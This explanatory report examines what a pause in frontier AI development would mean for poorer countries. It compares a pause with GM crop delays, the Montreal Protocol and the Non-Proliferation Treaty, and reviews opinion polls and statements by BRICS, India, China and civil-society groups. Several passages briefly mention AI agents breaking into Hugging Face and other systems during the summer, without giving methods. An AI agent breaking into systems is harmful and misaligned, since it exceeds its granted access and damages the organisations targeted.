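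A pause in AI differs from the delays to GM crops in the harm it is meant to prevent. Extensive reviews have found no evidence that GM crops harm people's health, so in hindsight the delays did little to make people safer. Nobody can say the same about pausing frontier AI, whose developers themselves warn of catastrophe. The crop studies help to estimate the losses a delay causes, but whether a pause is worth those losses depends on how much danger it removes.

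### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Rich countries had released most of these chemicals, so developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of them per person a year were given ten extra years to meet each deadline. Rich countries then brought their own deadline for CFCs forward, which widened the gap to 14 years. They ended nearly all production and use of CFCs by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010.

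China and India, where hundreds of millions of households still had no refrigerator, at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the CFCs used in refrigerators, even though it gave developing countries extra time to comply. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, paid for by the richer countries. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

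The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of doing without ozone-depleting chemicals. If new equipment for a refrigerator factory costs $1 million and the CFC-free version costs $1.2 million, the fund pays the $200,000 difference. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that approves projects, and neither group can outvote the other. Rich countries have paid in roughly $5 billion since 1991, and the budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million.

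The Montreal Protocol has worked better than almost any other environmental agreement. Every UN member has joined, and the world has stopped making and using about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Members allowed inhalers to keep using CFCs until manufacturers had replacements, so asthma patients did not have to go without medicine.

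A similar fund for an AI pause would have to pay for losses that are much harder to measure. A factory owner can document costs with two price quotations, but no such document exists for a malaria vaccine that a stronger model might have helped to design. The sums could also be larger. In the lowest of the estimates for Africa above, a one-year pause costs 80 cents per person a year. For the 1.3 billion people of Sub-Saharan Africa, that is about $1 billion a year, three times the Multilateral Fund's current yearly budget for the whole world.

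Later deadlines would also help fewer countries in an AI pause than they did in the CFC phase-out. The grace period helped India in the 1990s because it let factories that already used CFCs keep using them. Malawi trains no frontier models, so permission to keep training them for ten more years would be worth nothing to it. The permission might be worth a lot to India or the United Arab Emirates, which is why it would be risky. China's output of CFCs rose during its grace period, and the ozone layer could tolerate the increase for a while. But if a leading AI company moved its training to an exempt country, it could defeat the purpose of the pause within months.

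Cheating is easier to detect under a chemical ban than under an AI pause, because a training run leaves no trace in the air. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was making a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the case in which developing countries most often say that others broke a promise. It let the five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. All other members gave up the right to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for two promises. Under Article IV, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology, and members able to help them develop it are to do so, with special regard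 for developing countries. Under Article VI, all members are to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

More than half a century later, nine countries hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads, down from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. None of the original five nuclear powers has come close to giving up its arsenal.

Complaints about Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly concern export controls. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the countries that sold nuclear technology formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and decided what to sell and to whom, without giving buyers a vote. The group has since tightened its rules on the most sensitive equipment, which can make either reactor fuel or material for a bomb. In 2008 it exempted India, which had never signed the treaty, from its main restriction. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons and accepted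 inspections for decades could reasonably question what they had gained by doing so.

Countries that supply nuclear technology also have reasons to restrict its export. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it secretly worked towards a bomb in the 1980s, partly with equipment bought abroad. Export controls are not the only reason poor countries have few reactors. South Africa has the only working nuclear power station in Africa. A large reactor costs billions of dollars and produces about 1,000 megawatts, more than many African countries use at their peak.

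Smaller nuclear projects have delivered more than large ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency helped Zanzibar wipe out the tsetse fly, which spreads disease among cattle, by releasing males sterilized with radiation. It also supports cancer treatment and crop breeding. But much of the money comes from voluntary contributions, so a health ministry can't rely on it the way a refrigerator factory could rely on the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund.

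Developing countries lost some of their bargaining power in 1995. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide how long to extend it. Several developing countries wanted further fixed periods, so that the nuclear powers would have to show progress on disarmament before each renewal. The members extended it indefinitely instead. In 2017, 122 countries, most of them in the Global South, voted at the UN for a new treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country that has such weapons has joined it.

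Unlike the nuclear bargain, an AI pause would require the leaders in the technology to stop first. It could still come to resemble that bargain if they also restricted chips and distillation to keep AI out of dangerous hands. An Indian laboratory might then be promised AI for peaceful purposes, but its access would depend on what the leaders chose to sell.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has nonetheless benefited poor countries by helping to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, though they rarely mention this in disputes over it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. That didn't happen, partly because of the treaty, and people in Lagos and Jakarta are safer as a result. A pause that prevented an AI catastrophe would benefit poor countries in the same way, even if the leading countries broke every promise to help them.

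### Control, payment and expiry

| Case | What it restricted | Who could lift it | Who bore most of the cost | Compensation agreed in advance | Did it end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 suspension | Access to two finished models | US government | Anthropic and its users | None | Yes, within three weeks |
| GM crops | Planting of modified seed | National governments and courts | Farmers and malnourished children | None | In Kenya after ten years, though lawsuits went on; not for Golden Rice in the Philippines as of December 2025 |
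| Montreal Protocol | Making and using ozone-destroying chemicals | All members together | Industry and the rich countries that pay into the fund | Yes, before China and India joined | No, by design; the longer deadline for CFCs expired in 2010 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear weapons and, in practice, some civilian technology | Members for the treaty; suppliers for exports | Countries without nuclear weapons | A promise of help, with no fixed sum | No; a 25-year term became permanent |

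China and India got a compensation fund because the ozone treaty would have failed without them. If both had used CFCs in their new refrigerators, they could have offset much of the rich countries' reductions. Most of the Global South has no comparable leverage over an AI pause. The United States and China could halt nearly all frontier training alone, and Kenya could not prevent or reverse that by refusing to sign. The exceptions are countries that could host a laboratory that moves to avoid the pause, such as the United Arab Emirates or India, and perhaps Malaysia, which packages and tests chips. These countries could ask for compensation in return for joining. The least developed countries would have to rely on goodwill or negotiate as a group.

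The June suspension ended quickly for reasons that may not apply next time. The government was worried about a specific fault that a single company could fix, and that company was losing business every day. American users had also lost access, so they had as much reason to complain as users abroad. If Anthropic had been able to tell which users were foreign, only they would have lost access to Fable, and the US government would have been under much less pressure to restore it.

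A halt to frontier training would create even less pressure of this kind, because the people who would have gained most from a model that was never trained would not know who they were. Hundreds of millions of people can notice when a model they use is withdrawn. No family yet relied on Golden Rice, but its supporters could at least point to an actual grain and a known disease.

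## What surveys show about public opinion

In the Global South, pollsters have mostly asked people how they feel about AI in general rather than whether they want a pause in its development. People there tend to worry less about AI than people in rich countries do, but that is only weak evidence that they would oppose a pause. In the two Chinese surveys that covered both subjects, many people who welcomed AI also wanted its developers to stop for a while.

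### Polls that asked about a pause

The most detailed survey answers from outside the West come from China. Within a week of the Future of Life Institute's open letter in March 2023, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance surveyed 566 people online about the letter's proposal (*Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”*, 2023). A year later, Corvino and Li asked 1,028 students at Peking and Tsinghua universities about a worldwide pause (*Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, 2024).

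The newest poll covers only Western countries. According to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, the firm Public First interviewed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, just after Amodei's essay appeared.

| Who answered | What the pollsters offered | For a pause | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 566 people in China, April 2023 | At least six months without training models stronger than GPT-4, or without research on any large model | 33% | 31% |
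| 1,028 students in Beijing, April 2024 | At least six months' pause in large-scale AI worldwide | 35% | 43% |
| Adults in the US, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks, or further development for large benefits | 45–51% | 31–40% |

Another 30% of the first Chinese group thought a pause would have no effect, which is a different objection from not wanting one.

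Corvino and Li compare their result with American polls from 2023, in which 51% to 61% supported a pause. Nationality may explain only part of the difference, because the American polls covered adults of all ages and mentioned that technology leaders had signed the open letter.

The Chinese surveys also show that people can expect AI to benefit society and still want a pause. In the first one, 86% expected large AI models to affect society positively and 33% wanted some kind of pause. Those shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% of respondents, more than half of those who wanted a pause, held both views. Among the students, 80% thought AI would do more good than harm, and by the same arithmetic at least 15% thought so and also wanted a pause.

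Support for rules was much higher than support for a pause. In the 2023 survey, 91% of respondents wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model used in social services, as did 83% of those who opposed the pause. Among the students, 85% wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

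Neither group represents China as a whole. Many people in the first worked in AI, and the second were students at the country's two most selective universities. The students had to give their WeChat IDs to receive payment, so some may have given answers they thought the authorities would like. This matters more for the question on regulation, which the government favours, than for the one on a pause.

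A broader survey by the insurer AXA (2023) and the polling company Ipsos found far more support for stopping. Of almost 20,000 people in 15 countries, 70% wanted a break in research into AI and other disruptive technologies. But the public ranked AI only 11th among future risks, so many of those who agreed probably didn't feel strongly about it. The 70% figure also combines all 15 countries and doesn't measure support for pausing AI research alone.

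Comparable polls from India, Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya or Indonesia are hard to find, if any exist. Pollsters there would need a better question than Politico's. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that Politico justified the pause in its question by saying that AI is already good enough. A Malawian whose chatbot makes mistakes in every Chichewa sentence could reject that premise and still care about safety. Pollsters could make the question fairer by explaining that today's tools would keep working and stating how long the pause would last, what it might delay and what harm it might prevent.

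### Hope and worry in richer and poorer countries

The best comparison by income is Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026). It compares 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income ones, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Kenya and Brazil. Pew carried out nearly all the interviews between February and May 2026, before the September calls for a slowdown. Each figure is the median, or middle value, for a group of countries.

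| Share of adults who | High-income | Middle-income |
|---|---|---|
| expect AI to reduce jobs in the next 20 years | 55% | 36% |
| are not sure about its effect on jobs | 22% | 34% |
| expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor | 35% | 22% |
| feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 40% | 31% |
| feel more excited than concerned | 14% | 13% |
| have heard or read a lot about AI | 50% | 27% |
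| have heard nothing about it | 9% | 28% |

People in middle-income countries were less worried about AI than people in rich ones, but no more excited. The survey included none of the low-income countries, where most of the poorest people in Africa live.

Gallup's results, based on interviews with at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries, look much more positive (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). On average, 72% felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry (Cave, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*). More than 90% of people in China and Vietnam and more than two-thirds in Nigeria expected AI to make daily life better, compared with 36% in the United States.

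The two polls differ so much partly because Pew makes people weigh concern against excitement, while Gallup lets them report several feelings. Gallup's averages for positive and negative feelings add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents reported both. Gallup also counts curiosity as a positive feeling, though people can be curious about a technology they want their government to delay.

For *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI make them excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous. People in the Asia-Pacific region were far more excited than Europeans (64% compared with 39%) but no less nervous (52% compared with 50%). Latin Americans were also more excited than Europeans, at 56%, and slightly less nervous, at 47%.

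Optimism about AI may have peaked. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose in many countries between 2022 and 2025. Over the following year, that share fell in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed both times.

Averages for the Global South hide large differences between countries. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). IT-Online reported that about half of Brazilians were, roughly the same share as in the United States.

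People who are hopeful about AI still want limits on it. In another Ipsos survey, clear majorities in every region wanted governments to regulate AI, with the strongest support in Africa and the Middle East, according to Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports on a June 2026 Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Nigerians, Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians were the most positive about AI, yet loss of human control was among the common fears. Regulation can mean anything from privacy rules to a halt in training, so these answers don't show how many people would support a pause.

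In a 21-country poll for Google, Ipsos came close to asking about the speed of AI development, and found that people preferred advancing AI to protecting the industries it affects. But someone who would let AI replace typists might still want to delay a system that could escape human control.

### Who answers, and what they mean by AI

How pollsters reach people matters most in countries where many are offline. In 2025 Pew Research Center interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and South Africa. For the Google poll, Ipsos found people online, partly through "river sampling", which recruits them while they browse websites.

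Online samples probably overstate AI use in Africa, as in the Kenyan survey that put it at 97.5%. In 20 of the 21 countries in the Google poll, more than half of respondents had used an AI application in the past year. The poll included Nigeria and South Africa, so at least one of them was above half, far more than Microsoft estimates for either country. TechCabal's *AI optimism is sky-high in Africa* also reports a survey in which 92% of Nigerian and Ghanaian respondents said AI mattered in their daily lives. Many of those respondents were probably city dwellers with degrees and smartphones.

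Gallup doesn't ask people about their attitudes to AI if they have never heard of it, according to Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, so its results on attitudes leave them out. In India, 39% of adults told Pew that they had heard or read nothing about AI, according to Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries*. If 70% of the remaining adults felt positive about AI, they would make up only 43% of all adults. In Bangladesh, only 4% had heard a lot about AI, according to Search Engine Journal's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*.

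Some global polls are too small to compare countries. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* combines answers from more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds. That averages about 860 people a round, or about a dozen per country if all 70 took part each time.

Few people think of future systems when a pollster mentions AI. Gallup tested its questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, and most took AI to mean chatbots. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". So a Nigerian who says AI will improve her life is probably thinking of a tool that would keep running if training stopped. Several of the 48 refused to choose between hope and worry, and one Indian thought AI was dangerous now but might improve. Most surveys would record her as either worried or hopeful, depending on whether she was thinking of the present or the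 future.

Translation also makes survey results harder to compare. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally into Chinese, so they used "frontier AI", a more familiar phrase with a similar meaning. The UN Development Programme faced this problem in 36 languages for its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025). If the word for "pause" suggests a short rest in one language and a ban in another, the same policy will look more popular among speakers of the first.

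### Why people in poorer countries worry less

The simplest explanation for the gap is that people in middle-income countries know less about AI, and Pew's data allow a rough test. Among people who gave a definite answer, about 71% in high-income countries and 55% in middle-income countries expect AI to reduce jobs. Excluding those who were unsure therefore narrows the gap only from 19 percentage points to 16.

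Learning more about AI might also increase some worries while easing others. In about half of the countries in Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026), people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to expect job losses. Yet in many countries they also felt more optimistic about AI overall. People in Kenya who learn more about AI may therefore come to fear for their jobs without becoming more hostile to the technology. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* found that people in emerging economies trusted AI more even after researchers allowed for age and schooling.

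**Less exposure to job loss** is an explanation that fits some of the evidence. AI can automate a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries, and people in richer countries expect more job losses. The correlation between these expectations and output per person is 0.60, so income statistically accounts for about a third of the differences between countries. In India, 33% of people aged 18 to 34, who face a shortage of first jobs, expect job losses, compared with 20% of those over 50.

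People in the Philippines are among the less likely to expect job losses from AI, although many of them work in call centres. Fear for jobs also doesn't always lead to general worry about AI. In South Korea, about 76% expect AI to reduce jobs, but only 18% are more concerned than excited about it.

The countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, are also those where most people expect it to help the economy, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. This link explains little, because people who like AI tend to answer both questions favourably. Experience with AI can't fully explain the excitement either. In Gallup's poll, only 12% of Vietnamese used AI daily, about half the American share, yet they were far more hopeful than Americans.

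Weaker public services are a plausible reason for the difference in opinion, but none of these surveys tests it. Someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor compares a medical chatbot with no advice, while a Londoner compares it with her doctor. Pollsters could check this by comparing people in the same country who live near a clinic with those who live far from one.

Governments also influence what people hear about AI. Husan Chahal, who studies AI risk at the National Bureau of Asian Research, told Cave that many governments, especially in Asia, present AI mainly as a tool for economic development. People often trust those governments. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI. In UNDP's survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, according to The Star's *Study* (2025).

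High trust could make people less worried, but it doesn't show what they think of a pause. An Indian who trusts her government to regulate AI might see no need for a pause, or might accept one as soon as her government announced it.

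## What governments and civil society in the Global South have said

Few governments in the Global South have taken a public position on a pause. The official record shows that many of them expect large benefits from AI, but apart from China, hardly any has publicly objected to a halt at the frontier. Commentators nonetheless often assume that these governments oppose a pause because they expect to benefit from AI. In September 2026, the Irish Times similarly contrasted a West worried that AI will wipe out humanity with a rest of the world that wants access to it.

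### The BRICS declaration

BRICS is a group of eleven countries: Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Only Ethiopia is on the UN's list of least developed countries. On 12 September 2026, BRICS leaders adopted a 140-point declaration in New Delhi. The news site Ummid published it as *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026).

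BRICS leaders described AI as an "immense opportunity to stimulate economic growth and sustainable development for all". They asked for wider access to AI resources, safe and reliable systems, and cooperation on risks, according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026). They promised to work towards a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". They proposed no limit on how fast or how far anyone may develop AI.

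They mostly had practical uses in mind. The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026) mentions power grids, renewable energy, small manufacturers and bank cybersecurity. Existing or specialised AI can do much of this, so a halt to frontier training would not affect most of these plans. The day after the leaders adopted the declaration, Xi Jinping offered to help set up a BRICS open-source AI community, with training courses and support for smart factories. A pause would affect this offer more if Chinese companies also stopped training, because they would have fewer new models to share.

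The leaders' silence about restraint is weak evidence that they reject it. Amodei published his essay on the day they adopted the declaration, and diplomats usually settle such texts in advance. All eleven governments also had to agree on the wording, so a member that wanted a slowdown could not have added a call for one unless China and Russia agreed. But the drafters had known since July that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that some people in the industry wanted to slow down.

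One BRICS leader, South Africa's president Cyril Ramaphosa, responded to Amodei at the summit. He backed Amodei's call for outside checks and government oversight of AI companies, and said people should "neither fear AI nor approach it recklessly". He also proposed that BRICS create an international mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to ITWeb (2026).

### India: "no reason" to pause its own research

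On 21 September a reporter asked officials at India's IT ministry whether the country was considering a slowdown. The officials, whom the Press Trust of India did not name, replied that India was "not at the frontier end of it" and so had "no reason" to pause any of its own research. Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) also quotes them as saying that "the issue is coming up with frontier models". An official who believes this could support a pause at frontier companies such as OpenAI while opposing one in India.

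The officials also acknowledged the dangers. Companies in India already have to report cybersecurity incidents, including those that AI agents cause, and the officials said they were tightening the rules on when and how to report them.

India trains AI models. In *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*, Kumari reports that the government has chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian models, including one from the company Sarvam for a model with 105 billion parameters. By July the government had allocated 9.3 million hours of computing time on specialised chips. Kumari argues that slowing down could delay abilities that India is only beginning to build.

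Whether a pause would restrict India's programme depends on its threshold. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for a good recent chip, all 9.3 million chip-hours add up to about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. That total, which many Indian projects share, is only slightly above the 10^25 operations at which Anthropic's proposed rules from June would start to apply to a single developer. A pause that began at the level of the newest American models would therefore not restrict India's programme, although its engineers would have no stronger foreign models to learn from.

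When Indian analysts argue against slowing AI, they often mean slowing its adoption rather than frontier development. Ravi Venkatesan, who founded the Institute for Human Flourishing, told CNA that slowing the adoption of AI was "neither feasible nor desirable" for India. If Indian companies held back, he said, foreign ones would still sell AI to Indian customers, and small and informal businesses would lose the most. This is a good argument against India restraining itself alone, but it does not apply to a halt in frontier development, which would restrain the foreign companies and leave small Indian businesses free to use existing AI.

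Jaspreet Bindra, co-founder of the AI education firm AI&Beyond, told CNA that India should delay using AI where mistakes or hidden reasoning can do people permanent harm, for example in hiring, credit, welfare and health care. A government could do this without any agreement with the United States or China.

At the UN in September, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, urged Global South countries to make sure their concerns "do not get deprioritised", according to Outlook India. He also wanted them to share tools they had developed themselves.

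Advances in frontier AI have since begun to affect India's own policymaking. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. The ministry had not released it by 6 December and cited developments in advanced models as a reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Countries that build no frontier models may still have to rewrite their rules each time one is built elsewhere.

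### China's rejection, and what it rejected

China came closest to rejecting a slowdown. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (The New Indian Express, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). State media called the essay a script for a new Cold War.

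But Amodei had called for both slower frontier AI development and tighter limits on China's access to chips. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that the official attacks dealt overwhelmingly with how he wrote about China and only lightly with the pace of development. They add that Chinese media reported the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, in June and July, and that the government made no statement about them. This suggests that Beijing objected mainly to the restrictions, though the earlier calls were also less prominent and easier to ignore.

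Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism more often than rejection outside the Chinese government. Some commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. A few influential people in Chinese AI policy privately told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly worried about risks from frontier AI and interested in pacing as one response.

The distrust is easy to find in print. In Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicts that no company will really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Global Times is a state newspaper and presumably chooses experts who agree with it, but American critics of Amodei made much the same accusation.

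A second reason for Chinese reluctance to slow AI development is that the danger seems distant. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, explains that Chinese companies have less computing power and therefore believe that AI capable of rapidly improving itself is still a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree, and they worry more about deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that make people dependent, and social unrest.

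If Chan is right, the chip restrictions that Amodei supports make an agreement harder by giving Beijing a reason to distrust him and by helping to persuade Chinese developers that the danger is far away.

Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Guardian that China regards AI as a core part of national sovereignty and would not slow down on American companies' terms, the Greek news site Enikos reported. But in the same week, China published the third version of its AI safety framework, which covers autonomous agents and the possibility of AI that improves itself. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people assume. On 20 September, senior American and Chinese officials promised further talks on AI safety.

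None of this says much about poorer countries, which have no frontier companies to protect.

### Kenya, South Africa and the Call for Control

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement that 22 political leaders had signed, among them William Ruto of Kenya and Ramaphosa. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text. The signatories want:

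- companies to submit their models to mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access
- governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and to ensure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation
- UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds

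The text that Ruto and Ramaphosa signed does not ask for a pause, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that it does not outright suggest a slowdown. But mandatory testing can delay a release, and a meeting of states at a threshold would have little purpose unless they could decide to stop. Ruto and Ramaphosa have therefore accepted that safety may sometimes delay a new model. They also signed a promise to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

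South Africa and the United Arab Emirates supported both this statement and the BRICS declaration, nine days apart. Their governments evidently saw no contradiction in wanting both more access to AI and stronger control over the companies that build it.

Signing the statement may carry more risk for the United Arab Emirates than for South Africa, which has no frontier developer, because mandatory testing could one day apply to the makers of the Emirati Falcon models. The risk is small for now because, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the statement is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no new agency.

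No one from Latin America, South Asia, the Pacific islands or any least developed country had signed at the launch, and Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed either. Other leaders could still sign, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

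### Southern voices for a moratorium

A week later, on 29 September, some civil society groups asked for much more, calling for an immediate worldwide moratorium on developing, deploying and selling frontier AI. The coalition included more than 60 civil society organisations and experts, according to Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian group that campaigns for freedom of expression, joined the call and published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

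The signatories argue that a handful of companies should not decide how much danger the public must accept. They also list harms that have already begun, such as mass fraud, surveillance and the loss of entry-level jobs. The moratorium would end only when five conditions were in place:

1. independent testing and certification of advanced models
2. disclosure of incidents, failed tests and spending on safety
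3. legal duties to prevent harm to people and the environment, with liability for executives
4. a ban on abilities that nobody can reliably control
5. strict controls on AI in critical sectors, including health and finance

The moratorium would cover deployment and sale as well as training, so people could lose models they already use. The groups define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm, so whether a clinic in Lagos kept its AI tool would depend on how regulators judged the underlying model. Like the court order against Golden Rice, the moratorium has no end date, and none of its five conditions concerns access for poorer countries.

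A more modest proposal came from India. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, Mithun MK (2026) criticises BRICS leaders for offering "no restraint on frontier development" and wants India to negotiate a temporary, verifiable pause with the United States, China and other frontier states. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. Governments would agree in advance which abilities trigger more tests or a halt, and would review the agreement on a fixed date.

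Like Beijing, MK suspects that American companies could use a pause to preserve their lead, but he suspects the same of Chinese companies. He proposes combining restraint with wider access, public computing power and AI in local languages, because otherwise a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". He also admits that the Indian government has never publicly argued that some technical progress may need to slow down.

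One Nigerian organisation and one Indian columnist show that some support for a pause comes from outside rich countries, though neither can speak for their country. They differ on what a pause should involve. The Nigerian group would also stop the sale and use of AI, while the columnist, MK, wants people in poorer countries to get more AI during the pause.

### At the UN in July and September

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, gave every government an equal seat. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, and more than 4,000 people from 170 countries took part (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

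The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This fits the view that governments care most about benefits, but the ranking combines rich and poor governments, and a government that ranks safety second may still care a lot about it. The clearest warning in Geneva against stopping innovation came from a European co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia.

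The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warned that developing countries could become dependent on foreign AI, some of it trained on their own data. It added that a handful of large economies could not decide the rules alone.

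Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, were harsher. In a joint statement on 3 July, they wrote that the current course of AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) quotes their claim that a few American and Chinese corporations dominate AI and control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. The networks asked the UN for a model for AI that is led by the Global South and respects human rights and planetary limits, according to APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026).

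These networks object to who controls AI and what it is for. A two-year halt would not satisfy them by itself, because the same corporations would still own the data centres when it ended. Faster progress would not satisfy them either. Unlike the BRICS leaders, who welcomed Chinese open models as help, they see Chinese companies as part of the problem.

By September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, the subject had reached almost everyone. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the UN's annual debate, counted 128 delegations that raised AI, compared with five four years earlier. Many of them, he said, asked who designs it, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for the harm. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) quotes several speakers:

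- Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, refused to see developing countries "reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere".
- John Briceño, prime minister of Belize, expected well-governed AI to spread knowledge and improve public services, but feared that poorly governed AI would displace workers and deepen inequality.
- Donald Trump, by contrast, mocked the people who warn that AI could kill everyone.

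The count of 128 measures only attention to AI, since a delegation could raise the subject to praise AI, express fear of it or ask for money. But among these speakers, only the leader of the richest country represented dismissed the danger.

### Five reasons, and which of them a better pause could answer

| Reason | Who has given it | Could a better-designed pause answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI will bring growth and better services | BRICS leaders, Briceño, Indian analysts | Mostly, for tools that exist; not for benefits that need stronger models |
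| Those who want a slowdown want to keep their lead | Chinese officials and state media; MK | Partly |
| Others make the decisions | Wagner, the South Centre, MK | Largely, by giving more countries a say |
| A country needs AI of its own | BRICS leaders, India, China | Yes for most countries; hardly for China |
| The frontier is other countries' concern | Indian ministry officials | It is no objection to a pause by others |

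Official statements rarely separate the **expected benefits** of existing AI tools from those that would require stronger models. Ramaphosa spoke of reducing poverty and transforming medicine. A pause can leave existing tools in use, but it would delay any treatment that only a stronger model could find. Governments could shorten that delay or compensate for it, but not remove it. The Chinese surveys showed that some people expect AI to do good and still want a pause.

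Distrust is harder to overcome, because part of it is justified. Amodei wants to protect the American lead because he thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. He believes the chip restrictions make pacing possible, while Beijing sees them as proof that the plan is a trap. Better inspections could show China that American companies had stopped training, but not that Washington would give up its advantage afterwards.

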